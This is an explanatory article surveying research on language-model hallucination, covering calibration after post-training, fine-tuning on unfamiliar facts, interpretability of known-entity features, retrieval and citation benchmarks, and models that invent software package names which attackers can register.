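GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but also a high hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best current score because it gives far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1, although it recalls fewer facts. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three by score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Scores from the earlier and current leaderboards aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

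A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model might be certain of its answers to 50 questions and 60% confident in its answers to another 50. If it answers them all, it gets about 80 right and 20 wrong. Its score, right answers minus wrong ones, is then 60, compared with 50 if it abstains on the uncertain half. But its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never abstained. The rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and the model may have had some idea of the answers to those.

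These percentages also don't apply to the questions people usual­ly ask. Jackson and colleagues used a program to write questions from authoritative sources, and kept the ones that were hard enough for frontier models. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer. Such questions are likely to involve rare facts, but their difficulty doesn't establish how often those facts appear in training data. A physical constant that few people know, for example, may appear in hundreds of tables. Fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025, so recent events explain few of the errors.

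One test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions that reflect the interests of many users, and Wikipedia must support every answer. A model has probably trained on these facts, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of learning or recall than a result of missing mass. Unlike the tests by Calderon and colleagues, a benchmark that asks about each fact only once can't distinguish a failure to learn from a failure to recall, because the model might have answered a different question about the same fact correctly.

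### Calibration after post-training

The GPT-4 measurements that Kalai and Vempala reproduced, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), show how much post-training can damage calibration. The researchers grouped answers to multiple-choice exam questions by the probability the model gave them, and compared that probability with the share of correct answers in each group. The average difference, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error:

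ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |accuracy_*b* − confidence_*b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* the total. It rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after post-training, or from under one percentage point to more than seven. The exam covered many subjects and did not separate common facts from rare ones, so the result doesn't show that calibration suffered most in the long tail.

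Models can retain some information about their uncertainty after post-training, even when they don't report their confidence accurately. In the paper that introduced SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's assistants to state their confidence as a percentage. The models were more often right when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that answers a model gave more often were more likely to be correct.

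More recent tests mostly measure whether a model abstains, which depends on its willingness to guess as well as its calibration. A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict either. Jackson and colleagues found that the older Llama 3.1 405B scored better on their benchmark than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is more capable overall. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

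Training a model to reason before it answers can also make it abstain more or less often. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers. GPT-5.2 abstained substantially more often with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with reasoning. The researchers suggest that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. That could explain the GPT-5.2 result, but the two companies' training methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to test this explanation.

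### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can increase hallucination even if every training example is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They ran a controlled experiment with a version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions made from Wikidata facts. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question several times with different solved examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, and sorted the rest by how reliably it did.

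The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it became less accurate on other questions, including some it could previously answer. The drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also helped. The model did better overall after training on facts that it sometimes got right than after training only on the facts it knew best, perhaps because the less certain examples taught it to use knowledge it could not yet recall reliably.

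Gekhman and colleagues take their findings as evidence that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. A fine-tuning example whose answer the model can't recall may teach it to give answers it has no basis for. This would be a problem for developers who pay experts to write excellent answers about obscure subjects. Fan and colleagues cite a related finding from Lin and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning on human-labeled data can make a model less factual when the data contains information unfamiliar to the model.

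The experiment changed what the model learned in fine-tuning, so it is good evidence of cause and effect. It doesn't establish a link to pretraining frequency, because Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts by the model's own answers. A fact they classed as unknown could be absent from the pretraining corpus, rare in it, or common but hard to retrieve.

### Half-familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of a mechanism that determines whether Google's Gemma 2 models answer a question or decline. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active for athletes, films, songs and cities that the model could answer questions about, and others were active for names it could answer few questions about.

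The researchers then found that strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions about entities it knew, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent answers about entities it didn't. They had found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have taught the chat model to use a signal that already existed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features lead the model to decline factual questions by default, and "known entity" features, which activate on familiar names, suppress this default. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

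The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but can't recall the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers.

A person's name may appear thousands of times in a corpus while their birthday appears once or never. If recognition depends mainly on the name, a model should decline questions about people whose names it doesn't recognize and guess most often about people who are moderately well known. This might explain some errors that a count of the name alone would not predict. But neither team counted names or facts in the training text, so the link to frequency is an assumption. Anthropic's evidence comes from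 a small number of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Consistent with this account, Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinated more about real but obscure artworks and papers than about invented ones, and abstained more often on the invented ones. The questions about real and invented items used the same templates. The real papers had fewer than 50 citations, and the real artworks were by lesser-known artists in local galleries.

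The researchers suggest that obscure items leave traces in the training data that encourage a model to guess, while invented items leave none. But citation counts and local galleries are only rough signs of rarity, and an invented title may also look odd for reasons unrelated to frequency. A better test would use an open corpus to vary the frequency of the name and of the fact separately.

### Search results by popularity

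A search tool can supply a fact that a model never learned or can't recall. Kandpal and colleagues used a standard keyword search to find Wikipedia paragraphs for each question and added them to the prompt. With the added text, the models' accuracy depended less on how many relevant documents the training corpus contained, and it improved most on rare facts. Few other results about retrieval are based on counts from the models' own training text.

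Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern on PopQA, using page views to measure popularity. Retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects but could mislead a model about popular ones. With the best GPT-3 version, retrieval corrected wrong answers to about 17% of the questions and made correct answers wrong for about 10%. In most cases where retrieval made a correct answer wrong, the top search result did not contain the answer.

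Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed searching only when a subject's page views fall below a threshold, with a separate threshold for each kind of question. This improved accuracy and saved computation. The method works less well as a guide for current assistants, which can decide when to search, run several searches and read more than one page.

### Finding a source and reporting it correctly

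HalluHard tests search on harder tasks. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a separate language model wrote two follow-up questions for each. The tested model had to support its factual claims with citations, and an automatic judge looked up the sources, including the full text of PDFs.

Outside programming, a claim counted as a hallucination if its reference was wrong or if the source did not support the claim. The hallucination rate was the share of checked claims that were hallucinations. For programming, it was the share of responses with at least one invented package, import or function call. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time about references and 88% of the time about content.

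The table shows hallucination rates in percent for the two models that the team tested with and without web search. Both models date from late 2025.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
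| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and reduced it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. It did not help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Claude with programming. These rates count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so they do not measure false statements in the sense used so far. Without search, a model has to recall both the fact and its source.

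For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting these failures from the total gives the share of correctly referenced claims that the source did not support.

| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported claims among those with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 49% |
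| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 24% |

Search mostly solved the problem of finding a real source, but reporting its contents remained much harder, especially for GPT-5.2. One reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have had only a title, a summary and their own memory. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so Claude's better result may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read.

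Fan and colleagues suggest that content errors outnumber reference errors because a paper's title appears on many web pages, while its detailed findings may appear only in the paper. This is plausible for answers from memory, but the team did not count how often either appears in a corpus. Frequency also can't explain a mistake about a page the model has just read. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but the rates above combine the two groups.

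Conversation adds another source of error. In the tasks with citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. When a model repeats its own mistake, it is relying on text in the conversation, and the fact's frequency in pretraining matters little. In programming, the hallucination rate fell in later turns, apparently because the questions became narrower.

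### Invented software packages

Programmers often install packages of reusable code by name from a public registry. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code for the next person who follows the recommendation. A package's existence is easy to check, unlike most claims in a long answer.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a study by Spracklen and colleagues of how often models invent software package names. The original study tested models from 2023 and 2024, and invented names made up an average of 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses about Python and JavaScript. The rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, with DeepSeek V3.2, the only open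 model, at 4.80%. None of the new models improved on the lowest rate in the original study, which was 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Earlier versions of the paper reported higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, because Churilov had compared names with outdated lists and counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package's import name can differ from the name used to install it. For example, the image library Pillow is imported as PIL. Checking names against the live registries and correcting such errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

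The ranking again depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it mentioned but had the smallest share of responses with an invented package (2.15%). It declined or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and those responses couldn't contain an invented package.

The models often invented the same packages, whereas guesses at a stranger's birthday usually differ from one attempt to the next. All five produced the same 104 nonexistent names, down from 127 in the earlier versions. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, but about 42% of the mentions. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from a registered package's name.

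Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which several models then learn. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. The web framework Ember, for example, has a module called "@ember/service", which looks like a separate package but comes only as part of the main one.

Both explanations involve patterns that could be common in the training text, so the errors need not come from rare facts. Churilov did not count the names in a corpus, but someone could count them in the training data of an open model such as OLMo. If the invented names already appear there, the model may have learned other people's mistakes.

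The risk is real, although attackers seem to exploit few of the names. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed them.

A coding tool could reject nonexistent packages by checking the registry before installation. This check would miss malicious packages that attackers had already registered, and mistakes in how a program uses a real package. In Fan and colleagues' programming tests, invented functions and arguments were more common than invented packages.
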